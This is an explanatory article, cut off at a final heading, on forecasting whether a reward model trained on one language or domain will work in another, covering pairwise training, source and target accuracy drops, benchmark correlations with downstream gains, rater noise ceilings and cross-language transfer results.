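# Predicting whether a reward model will generalize to a new deployment context

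## What a reward model is and how its deployment context can differ

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments of quality, mostly from people and sometimes from another AI system, and then use its scores where new judgments would cost too much. It usually scores text generated by a language model, either to pick the best of several drafts or to train the language model to write better ones.

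A reward model's source is the setting whose judgments trained it, and its target is the setting where someone means to use it. The two often differ, as when a team has ratings of English conversations but wants to score Turkish ones, or has a checker for mathematics but wants to use it for chemistry. Transfer is how well a reward model trained on the source judges the target. Measuring it directly requires trusted judgments from the target, which the team usually lacks, so there is interest in forecasting transfer before deployment. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) note in *Reuse Your Rewards* that unlabelled text in many languages may be easy to obtain, while preference data for a new language in principle requires human raters.

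A reward model can be reused because it is a separate component from the agent it trains. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting the training of an AI agent in two. A reward model learns from user feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They assumed that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They also said the plan depends on the reward model generalizing correctly from its data.

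### Training on pairs of responses

The usual training record holds a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that a rater chose and the response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. Comparisons are popular because a person who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still know which of two answers is better, as Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores $r$ into a probability that the rater chooses the first response:

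$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. The loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The strength of the correction to the scores is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so the correction is more than twice as strong in the second case.

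The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 0.69, and Zhao shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. If average scores fall when a team moves from English to Turkish, the fall alone is no evidence that the responses got worse or that the reward model became less accurate.

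One can check how well a reward model orders responses by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. One can also check calibration, such as whether the higher-scoring response is preferred the predicted 69% of the time when the scores differ by 0.8. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports very good calibration in reward models trained and tested on judgments of helpfulness, and slight under-confidence when judgments of harmlessness were mixed in. Both results concern test data from the same source as the training data, so Bai and colleagues limit their trust in the scores.

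A reward model can also be trained on labels for single outputs instead of pairs. For summarization, Wu and colleagues trained one as an ordinary classifier on summaries individually marked good or bad.

### Scalar models, generative judges and verifiers

Reward models differ in how they judge responses. A scalar reward model is built from an existing language model by adding a linear layer that turns the network's internal vector for the prompt and response into a score. A generative judge is a language model that gives its judgment in words, often after writing a critique. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a variant in which the developer asks the model whether the response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward.

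A reward model can also be implicit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but a response can still be scored by how much the training raised its probability. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit models with ordinary scalar ones. On held-out source data, the two performed about equally, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from elsewhere, the scalar model won more than 90% of the time. Two reward models can therefore perform similarly on source data and still differ widely on the target.

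Whether generative judges transfer better than scalar models is less clear, so the type of model alone is a weak basis for a forecast. A survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reports that generative judges generalize more robustly to unfamiliar data. But scalar models did best on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark in which the right response depends on the style the user asks for, and the top model ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly.

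A verifier judges something narrower than quality, namely whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct. An outcome verifier looks only at the final answer and returns 1 or 0. It may be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs a set of tests, or it may be a trained model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its total reward as a sum over steps,

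$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $z_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step $t$. If a student-like solution makes a sign error in step 3 and a second one in step 4 that cancels it, an outcome verifier passes the solution, while a good process reward model marks down step 3. Process reward models can themselves be scalar or generative.

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them by sampling instead. They have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and use the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer as the step's label, so six successes in eight tries give a label of 0.75. The label depends on the model that wrote the continuations as well as on the step, which is another way a process reward model can be tied to the source of its training data.

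### Choosing the best of n and supplying the reward

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. This is harder for the reward model than ordering a pair, because the right response must score higher than all the others. None of the reward models that Zhou and Li tested ranked the right response first out of four more than 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

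In reinforcement learning the scores change the language model. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the size of the penalty. For a fixed prompt the ideal result has a closed form, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose that only the two responses from the earlier example are possible and that the starting model writes each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes the higher-scoring one 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $e^{8}$, nearly 3,000 to 1. The arithmetic is the same if the reward model has the two in the wrong order, and then the trained model almost always writes the worse response.

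### New prompts, new responses, a new standard

Every judgment depends on a prompt, the responses a model or person wrote to it, and the standard the rater applied. Any of these can differ in the new deployment context.

Lin and colleagues isolated a change in prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same labelers had judged both sets, so the sets differed mainly in their texts. To study a change in responses, they kept the prompts of an existing dataset, had the language model LLaMA3-8B write new responses, and used GPT-4 to judge them.

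Changes in prompts and changes in responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy by different amounts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model for English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% on the English originals to 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. They tested one small reward model on one task, and some of the drop may come from translation blurring the difference between two summaries. Still, a forecaster who compares only the source and target prompts may miss the change that reduces accuracy more.

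Responses also change when the language model is being trained against the reward model. The language model drifts towards text unlike anything the raters saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate, as Pan and colleagues put it. Bai and colleagues measured reward model accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% on responses from successively more optimized systems. They attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. Unfamiliar text is probably not the main cause, because their reward model was trained on data from all three systems.

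When the standard for judging responses changes, a reward model can prefer the wrong response more often than the right one. Bai and colleagues collected one set of judgments about which response was more helpful and another about which was more harmful, the latter on prompts that raters had written to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on only one set did significantly worse than chance on the other. If their scores were simply unrelated to the new standard, they would be right about 50% of the time, so a lower accuracy means that the learned preference tends to be the opposite of the new one. This makes sense when a flat refusal is both the safest response and the least helpful. The prompts also differ between the two sets, so the example does not isolate the effect of changing the standard.

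*RMGAP* keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt. One item has four definitions of "armed robbery". A terse, formal definition is correct when the prompt requests a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one is correct when the prompt is about a safety workshop for teenagers. Because the prompt states the standard, a reward model could in principle follow it. When only the raters in the target context know the standard, the text gives no evidence of it.

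Zhao distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that labels them doesn't, from concept shift, in which the rule itself changes. A reward model's input is the prompt together with the responses, so new prompts and new responses are both covariate shift, while a new standard for judging responses is concept shift. Moving to another language can change all three at once. Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a good response in English remains good in Spanish, but they allow for exceptions where culture affects the judgment.

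Unlabelled target examples can reveal new prompts and new responses. LeVine and colleagues tried a detector that uses only the reward model's two scores. Given one shifted and one unshifted example, it ranked the shifted one as more unusual 63% of the time for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% for both, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are rather weak, perhaps because the detector depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Bai and colleagues instead used the network's internal activations, and separated the harm-seeking prompts from ordinary ones about 85% of the time, or 94% once the detector had seen ten examples.

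A detector that uses only unlabelled data cannot detect a change in how raters judge responses. If two deployment contexts have the same prompts and responses, but their raters make opposite choices on every pair, then every statistic of the unlabelled data is the same in both. Yet a reward model that is 72% accurate in the first is 28% accurate in the second. Bai and colleagues' detector picked up the unusual prompts but not the reversed preference that came with them.

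### What a forecaster may know about the target

Which forecasting methods are open depends on what information is to hand.

| What the forecaster has | What it permits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the target | Comparing recorded properties of source and target, such as the typological features of two languages (word order, for instance) | How the actual prompts and responses read |
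| Measured transfer between other sources and targets | Extrapolating from a source's record elsewhere, training a model to rank sources, or rehearsing on a substitute shift | Whatever is peculiar to this target |
| Unlabelled target prompts and responses | Computing a divergence (a number for how far apart two distributions are), or estimating accuracy from the reward model's own outputs | A changed standard |
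| A few target labels | Measuring accuracy directly on an audit sample | Small losses |

A description of a new deployment context is easy to get, but it may say little about whether a reward model will generalize there. Wu and colleagues tried and failed to use features of languages to predict how well a reward model in one language would improve a language model in another. Measured transfer was a better guide. A source language that worked well for one target usually worked well for others, so they suggest choosing a source based on how well it has worked for targets already tested. They had only six languages for summarization and three for dialogue, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

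Rehearsal also belongs with measured transfer because it needs labels on both sides of a shift, though not the one the team is concerned with. For example, a team with no Turkish judgments might train a reward model on its English judgments alone and test it on its Spanish ones.

Labels from the target context are the only direct evidence of how responses should be judged there, and even a few help. With 100 labelled pairs and a true accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a reversal like the one between helpfulness and harmlessness, but far too imprecise to detect a two-point loss like the one LeVine and colleagues found for translated prompts.

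## Deciding what the forecast should predict

"Will this reward model generalize?" can mean several questions whose answers can differ. A team that trained its reward model on English judgments might want to use it to score Turkish conversations. It might find that the model is ten points less accurate in Turkish, that no reward model it could train on Turkish data would do better, and that using the model's scores to choose among drafts still improves the output. These findings matter for different decisions, so the team should know which decision it faces before it picks a forecasting method.

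| What to predict | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target | Whether the scores are good enough to use, and how much human checking they need |
| Source drop: accuracy on the source minus accuracy on the target | Whether accuracy measured on the source can stand in for accuracy on the target |
| Target drop: accuracy of a model trained on the target minus that of the transferred one | Whether to pay for target judgments and train a new reward model |
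| Ranking of candidate sources | Which existing reward model or dataset to reuse |
| Downstream gain | Whether to select or train a language model's outputs with the scores |

### Two ways to measure a loss

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that researchers usually compare a model's accuracy in a new setting only with its accuracy in the old one. They add a comparison with a model trained in the new setting. Let the first letter stand for the training data and the second for the test data, so that $SS$ is accuracy on the source after training on the source, $ST$ is the same model's accuracy on the target, and $TT$ is the accuracy on the target of a model trained there. Then

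$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST, \qquad \text{in-domain difference} = SS - TT.$$

Adding and subtracting $TT$ in the source drop gives

$$SS - ST = (SS - TT) + (TT - ST),$$

so the source drop equals the in-domain difference plus the target drop. The in-domain difference doesn't involve $ST$ at all. It reflects how much harder the target is for a model with its own training data there, which has nothing to do with transfer.

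Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for three settings, A, B and C. Four of the possible moves are enough to show the problem.

| Move | $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| B to C | 80 | 65 | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | −10 | 5 |

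The model trained on A loses 15 points on both B and C. A model trained on B would recover 5 of those points there, but a model trained on C would score 5 points lower there than the existing one, so paying for labels from C would be a mistake. In the last row, accuracy rises by 5 points after the move, but a model trained on B would score another 5 points higher.

Calderon and colleagues suggest how a negative target drop could arise. A model trained on elementary mathematics can solve the warm-up problems in a graduate course, while a model trained only on graduate problems may not learn even the basics because those problems are too hard. With reward models, a more ordinary reason is unequal amounts of training data. The team may have 50,000 English judgments but be able to afford only 500 Turkish ones. Calderon and colleagues gave all the settings within a task equal amounts of training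 data, which is the right choice for studying transfer. For a purchasing decision, however, $TT$ should be the accuracy of the model the team could afford to train.

The distinction also changes how to interpret the losses in the previous section. LeVine and colleagues measured a source drop after translation, and some of it might remain even for a reward model trained on translated pairs. The decline that Bai and colleagues saw on increasingly good responses is probably almost all in-domain difference, because their reward model had already trained on such responses.

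When every setting serves equally often as source and as target, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because $SS$ and $TT$ then have the same average. Both drops average 2.5 points over all six moves between A, B and C. Over just the three moves to a harder setting, however, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages under 2. The source drop on a deliberately difficult test set can therefore make transfer look much worse than it is.

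Calderon and colleagues also show when the target drop is the steadier of the two. If sources and targets come from the same pool of settings, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(SS - ST) - \mathrm{Var}(TT - ST) = 2\big[\mathrm{Cov}(TT, ST) - \mathrm{Cov}(SS, ST)\big].$$

The source drop varies more whenever accuracy on the target follows the target's difficulty more closely than the model's record on the source. That was the usual pattern in their measurements on ordinary language tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarization. This is inconvenient for forecasters because $SS$ is the number everyone has, but $TT$ is more informative. Measuring $TT$ takes enough target labels to train a model, and far fewer would be enough to measure $ST$ directly.

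### Ranking the candidate sources

A team that has already decided to reuse a reward model only needs to know which source is best. For a fixed target, $TT$ is the same whatever the source, so ranking sources by accuracy on the target or by target drop gives the same order. Ranking them by source drop can give a different order, because a small source drop may only mean that the model wasn't very good to begin with. In the table, A and B both lose 15 points on C, but A ends up at 75 and B at 65. A and C both reach 75 on B, with source drops of 15 and −5.

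Ranking sources is easier than predicting accuracy, because an error that affects every source equally doesn't change the order. A forecast that is ten points too high for every source still identifies the best one. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best source is good enough to use.

The cost of a wrong ranking depends on how far apart the candidates are. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, measure it as regret,

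$$100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in true quality from training a language model with a given reward model. If the best candidate would have given a gain of 0.20 and the chosen one gives 0.15, the regret is 25%. Swapping two nearly equal candidates costs almost nothing, though it counts as an error in a rank correlation.

### Why accuracy can mislead about downstream gain

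Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, while selection and training depend mostly on the highest-scoring responses. Suppose that 5% of a language model's responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others, and that it orders every other pair correctly. A random pair contains exactly one flawed response about 9.5% of the time, so pairwise accuracy is about 90%. But a batch of 16 responses contains at least one flawed response with probability $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, so best-of-16 selection would return a flawed response more than half the time.

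In reinforcement learning, the effect of an error also depends on how likely the language model is to write the response. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one prompt and no similarity between responses. Training changes the log-odds score behind each response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. Say an excellent response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.20, and everything else has reward −1. The average is −0.62. The upward push on the excellent response is $0.01 \times 1.62$, about 0.016, and the push on the mediocre one is $0.20 \times 1.42$, about 0.28. Training therefore heads for the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent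 response starts out rare enough.

If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, it no longer distinguishes mediocre from bad, which lowers its accuracy, but training now moves straight towards the excellent response. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. Other errors are benign, such as a wrong score for a response the language model would hardly ever write. Harmful errors include high scores for bad responses and middling scores for bad responses that are common.

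### How well benchmark accuracy has predicted gains

The 2024 paper *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set of preferences predicts how well a trained language model performs. Two larger tests of this link were at least partly more encouraging.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. To test best-of-n selection, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models choose one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high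 correlation easier to get.

One study used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the nine tests. Three deliberately poor reward models produced weaker language models, the lowest averaging 38.0. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on the related model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was the best of the 17 at best-of-n selection, but the language model trained with it averaged only 54.5.

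Malik and colleagues don't report an overall correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, but the scores they list give a correlation of about 0.72 across all 17 runs. Without the three poor reward models, it is about −0.72. So the benchmark could identify bad reward models, but among the decent ones higher scores went with worse results, mostly because the top scorers came from outside the Tulu family. The family of the language model being trained is part of the deployment context here, and a score for the reward model alone doesn't account for it.

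*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. PPE also has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label the same 8,000 sets of responses, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's labels, and collected 12,190 user votes on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on the human preferences correlated at 0.77 with how much users liked the model trained on its labels. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with how much users liked the trained models.

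The correlation of 0.77 is based on nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked the best predictor from many they tried. They also trained the language model with DPO on a fixed batch of responses, so it could not shift towards new responses for the reward model to score during training. They computed best-of-n scores on the benchmark, but only as possible predictors of the DPO results, so PPE reports no correlation between its metrics and how well a reward model performs when deployed for best-of-n.

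The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the categories of prompts where a reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. A forecast of average accuracy on Turkish conversations might therefore be less useful than a forecast of accuracy on the kind of Turkish conversation where the reward model does worst.

Later tests have mostly found weaker links. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, found that higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on a chat benchmark, and that a smaller reward model encouraged longer answers. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and true gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as the true standard for both accuracy and gain, and they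 measured accuracy on the training prompts, so neither a changed standard nor new prompts can explain the weak link. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if the worse response scores below the language model's average. This version usually predicted gain better, but its correlation with gain also stayed below 0.4.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a bulleted list where the real difference was empathy. Across the judges they tested, accuracy correlated with the trained model's performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on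 the benchmark, while the share of pairs judged correctly and for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from a handful of judges, several of which Lai and colleagues had themselves trained to give better reasons.

Personal preferences may be harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of good responses that differ in whether they suit a particular user. Accuracy on these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. The study included only six reward models, and with so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, though Ma and colleagues consider the results strong evidence for their benchmark.

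On this evidence, a forecast of accuracy is a reasonable guide for best-of-n selection with general-purpose reward models. For reinforcement learning, it can rule out a bad reward model but is a poor way to choose among good ones. These studies also weren't designed to test reward models moved to a new language or subject, where the link between accuracy and gain could be weaker. Wu and colleagues did move reward models between languages, and also found that accuracy did not always predict gain.

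### The noise ceiling

A reward model's measured accuracy is its rate of agreement with human raters, who often disagree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 framework for simulating human feedback, a person agreed with the majority of three other people 66% of the time. *DMoERM*, a 2024 paper on training reward models, reports that human preference labels are usually 60–75% consistent. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also from 2024, cites agreement rates of 76% for summarization and 73% for general instructions. Where raters agree about 65% of the time, a reward model with 65% accuracy may be doing as well as a person.

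How much better it could do depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose every pair has a truly better response and each rater independently finds it with probability $r$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2.$$

Agreement of 65% gives $r \approx 0.77$. A perfect reward model would then match a single rater 77% of the time. This is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy anyone could measure. *TripScore*, a 2025 paper on judging travel plans, uses a three-option version of this formula. People agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implied that a typical rater was right 83.9% of the time. With this correction, a model's raw agreement of 60.3% became an estimated true accuracy of 68.9%.

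But perhaps 30% of the pairs are obvious and the other 70% are matters of taste. Raters then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 65%. No reward model can do better than 65% on these labels, because nothing in the text predicts which response a rater will choose in the second group. So 65% agreement is compatible with any accuracy ceiling from 65% to 77%.

The ceiling can also create a source drop on its own. Suppose a reward model finds the truly better response 85% of the time in both English and Turkish, but English raters agree with each other 75% of the time and Turkish raters 65%. By the formula for independent errors, the model's measured accuracy would be about 75% in English and 69% in Turkish. The six-point source drop would be entirely in-domain difference, and training on Turkish data would not remove it. A team should therefore measure agreement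 among its Turkish raters before interpreting the drop.

Majority votes give less noisy labels than single raters. In *TASTE*, a 2026 dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, the average rater matched the majority of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time. A model can score higher by consistently predicting the majority's choice, but *TASTE* treats accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

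A reward model with accuracy close to the ceiling may still be bad, since it could be making its mistakes on the easy pairs. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately by how strongly the raters agreed. A reward model that is right on nearly all the unanimous pairs and at chance on the split ones is much better than one that is 65% accurate on both. Near the ceiling, overall accuracy may not even rank judges sensibly. On the human preferences from PPE, Lai and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 65.1% for RRM-32B, the judge whose language model collapsed.

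## Forecasting from similarity between languages

The forecast that takes the least work uses only a description of the target. The usual hypothesis is that a reward model transfers best between languages with similar structures, so a team with English judgments would expect better results in German than in Turkish. The idea comes from other language tasks, where, as Wu and colleagues note, researchers commonly use grammar and script to predict how well a model trained in one language will work in another.

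The standard record of language structure is the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), a database that gives each language one of a few values on each of many features. Feature 81A, for example, is the usual order of subject, object and verb. English, Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese have the value "SVO", Turkish has "SOV", and German has "no dominant order", because its verb changes position between main and subordinate clauses. A simple measure of similarity between a source $s$ and a target $t$ is the share of features on which their values $v_f$ match,

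$$\text{sim}(s,t) = \frac{\#\{f \in F : v_f(s) = v_f(t)\}}{|F|},$$

where $F$ is the set of features with a value for both languages. On feature 81A alone, English is closer to Vietnamese than to German. The measure also gives the number of consonants in a language as much weight as its word order, although a reward model that reads text never hears a consonant.

### Transfer between six languages

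Wu and colleagues measured transfer between all pairs of six languages in summarization and three in dialogue (English, Spanish and Russian). They trained a language model to do the task in each target language, then optimized its outputs with a reward model from each source language, using either best-of-64 selection or reinforcement learning. For dialogue they relied mainly on best-of-64, because reinforcement learning worked poorly on that dataset. Two large language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, compared the optimized outputs with the original model's, and people also judged the English and Spanish outputs. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the optimized output won, so 50% means no gain.

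A transfer matrix shows the measured transfer for every pair of source and target. This one gives PaLM-2-L's win rates, in percent, for best-of-64 summaries, with a row for each source and a column for each target.

| | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
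| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

The six same-language entries average 58.7% and the 30 others average 58.8%, which counts against the similarity hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that the Turkish reward model would do best on Turkish, but it came fifth of six. The English reward model was the best for every target language, and the Russian one was the worst even for Russian.

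People preferred the improved outputs in all 28 combinations of source, target and method that they judged, with win rates from 51.9% to 71.4%. Each win rate comes from only 100 or 250 comparisons, so the human judgments confirm that transfer works but are too few to rank the sources.

Reward models were less accurate when the language changed. On summaries that people had labelled good or bad, they were right an average of 70.2% of the time in their own language and 66.7% in another. Wu and colleagues suggest why this drop didn't lead to worse outputs. A Turkish reward model may have learned to favour certain Turkish words that were common in good summaries. A Turkish language model can exploit that bias by using those words, but a Spanish one rarely writes them. Their evidence is that word counts alone explained 65% of the variance in a reward model's scores when it scored its own language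 and 63% when it scored another. This difference is very small, so it is weak support for the explanation.

### The predictors that failed

Wu and colleagues then looked for a predictor of these results. Languages' shares of the base model's pretraining text didn't match their ranking as sources. Russian had the second-largest share but ranked last as a source for best-of-64.

Wu and colleagues also reject the amount of reward-model training data as a predictor, but some of their results support it. English had 14,031 rated summaries and the other languages had between 7,679 and 8,741, with Russian lowest. The rank correlation between these amounts and the source languages' average best-of-64 win rates is 0.83. In dialogue, English had the most data and Russian the least, and the source languages ranked in that order for all three target languages. Six languages are too few for a correlation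 of 0.83 to be convincing, and for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge, it falls to about 0.09. Still, the simplest explanation for English's success at best-of-n is that its reward model had more judgments to learn from. Wu and colleagues mention the number and quality of English annotators as a possible cause, along with modelling choices that may suit English.

The effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data. Russian, the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin alphabet, was the weakest source for best-of-64, but it also had the fewest judgments.

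Accuracy was hardly a better predictor. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by their reward models' accuracy on labelled summaries and by the win rates those models produced. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.1. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so accuracy picked the better of two sources about 55% of the time. For example, the English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German summaries, at 62.2%, but it produced the highest best-of-64 win rate for German.

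The best source language also depended on how the reward model was used. On German, with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 46.5% with best-of-64 and 63.9% with reinforcement learning. Any measure of similarity between Vietnamese and German is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results.

Wu and colleagues also tried KL divergence, which here measures how far reinforcement learning moved the language model from its starting point. They saw no clear relation with win rates judged by PaLM-2-L. Win rates judged by GPT-4 correlate with it at about 0.70 over the 36 pairs, partly because training on Russian barely moved or improved the language model. But this divergence can't be used for a forecast because it is known only after training.

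### How much 123 tests can show

To test similarity itself, Wu and colleagues took the 123 WALS features with a value for all six languages. For each feature, they tested whether win rates were higher between languages with the same value than between languages with different values. With so many tests, some features will pass by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. A feature then needed a p-value below about 0.0004, and none passed. Without the correction, four did: the number of consonants, the ratio of consonants to vowels, definite articles, and distributive numerals (ways of saying "two each").

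If no feature had any effect, 123 tests at the 5% level would still yield about six false positives on average. Finding four positives is therefore no evidence that similarity has an effect, and Wu and colleagues consider all four probably spurious.

The result isn't strong evidence against similarity either, because a test on six languages has little power. If a feature splits the languages into two groups of three, the test compares the 12 cross-language win rates within groups with the 18 between groups. In the best-of-64 matrix, these 30 win rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.6. That difference would have to be nine or ten points to pass the corrected threshold, which is more than the gap between the best and worst sources for most targets. The win rates also aren't independent, since the same six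 reward models produced all of them.

The matrix itself is more informative than the t-tests. Most of its spread comes from the targets, since Russian outputs improved a lot with any reward model and English ones improved little. One can write each win rate as

$$w_{st} = \mu + a_s + b_t + e_{st},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the effect of the source, $b_t$ is the effect of the target and $e_{st}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. The targets account for 83% of the variance, the sources for 14% and the pairs for about 2%. For reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge, the pairs account for 11%, some of which is noise in the judging. Similarity belongs to a pair, so its effect should appear mainly in $e_{st}$, where there was little for any feature to explain. This is also why a source's record on other targets worked better as a guide.

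Those six languages all have plenty of text, though, and a larger matrix of training and test languages from a similar problem does show an advantage for related languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained language models on reasoning problems in each of 11 languages and tested them in 14. A program checked the answers, so no reward model had to transfer. Italian was not a training language, but training on Spanish raised Italian scores by 25.8 points and training on French by 25.0, while no other single language raised them by more than 23.6. On kinds of problem absent from training, however, Thai training raised Italian scores slightly more than Spanish or French training did. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training on Swahili and by only 20.5 after training on the next-best language, Telugu, which is unrelated to Swahili.

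### English judgments against translated ones

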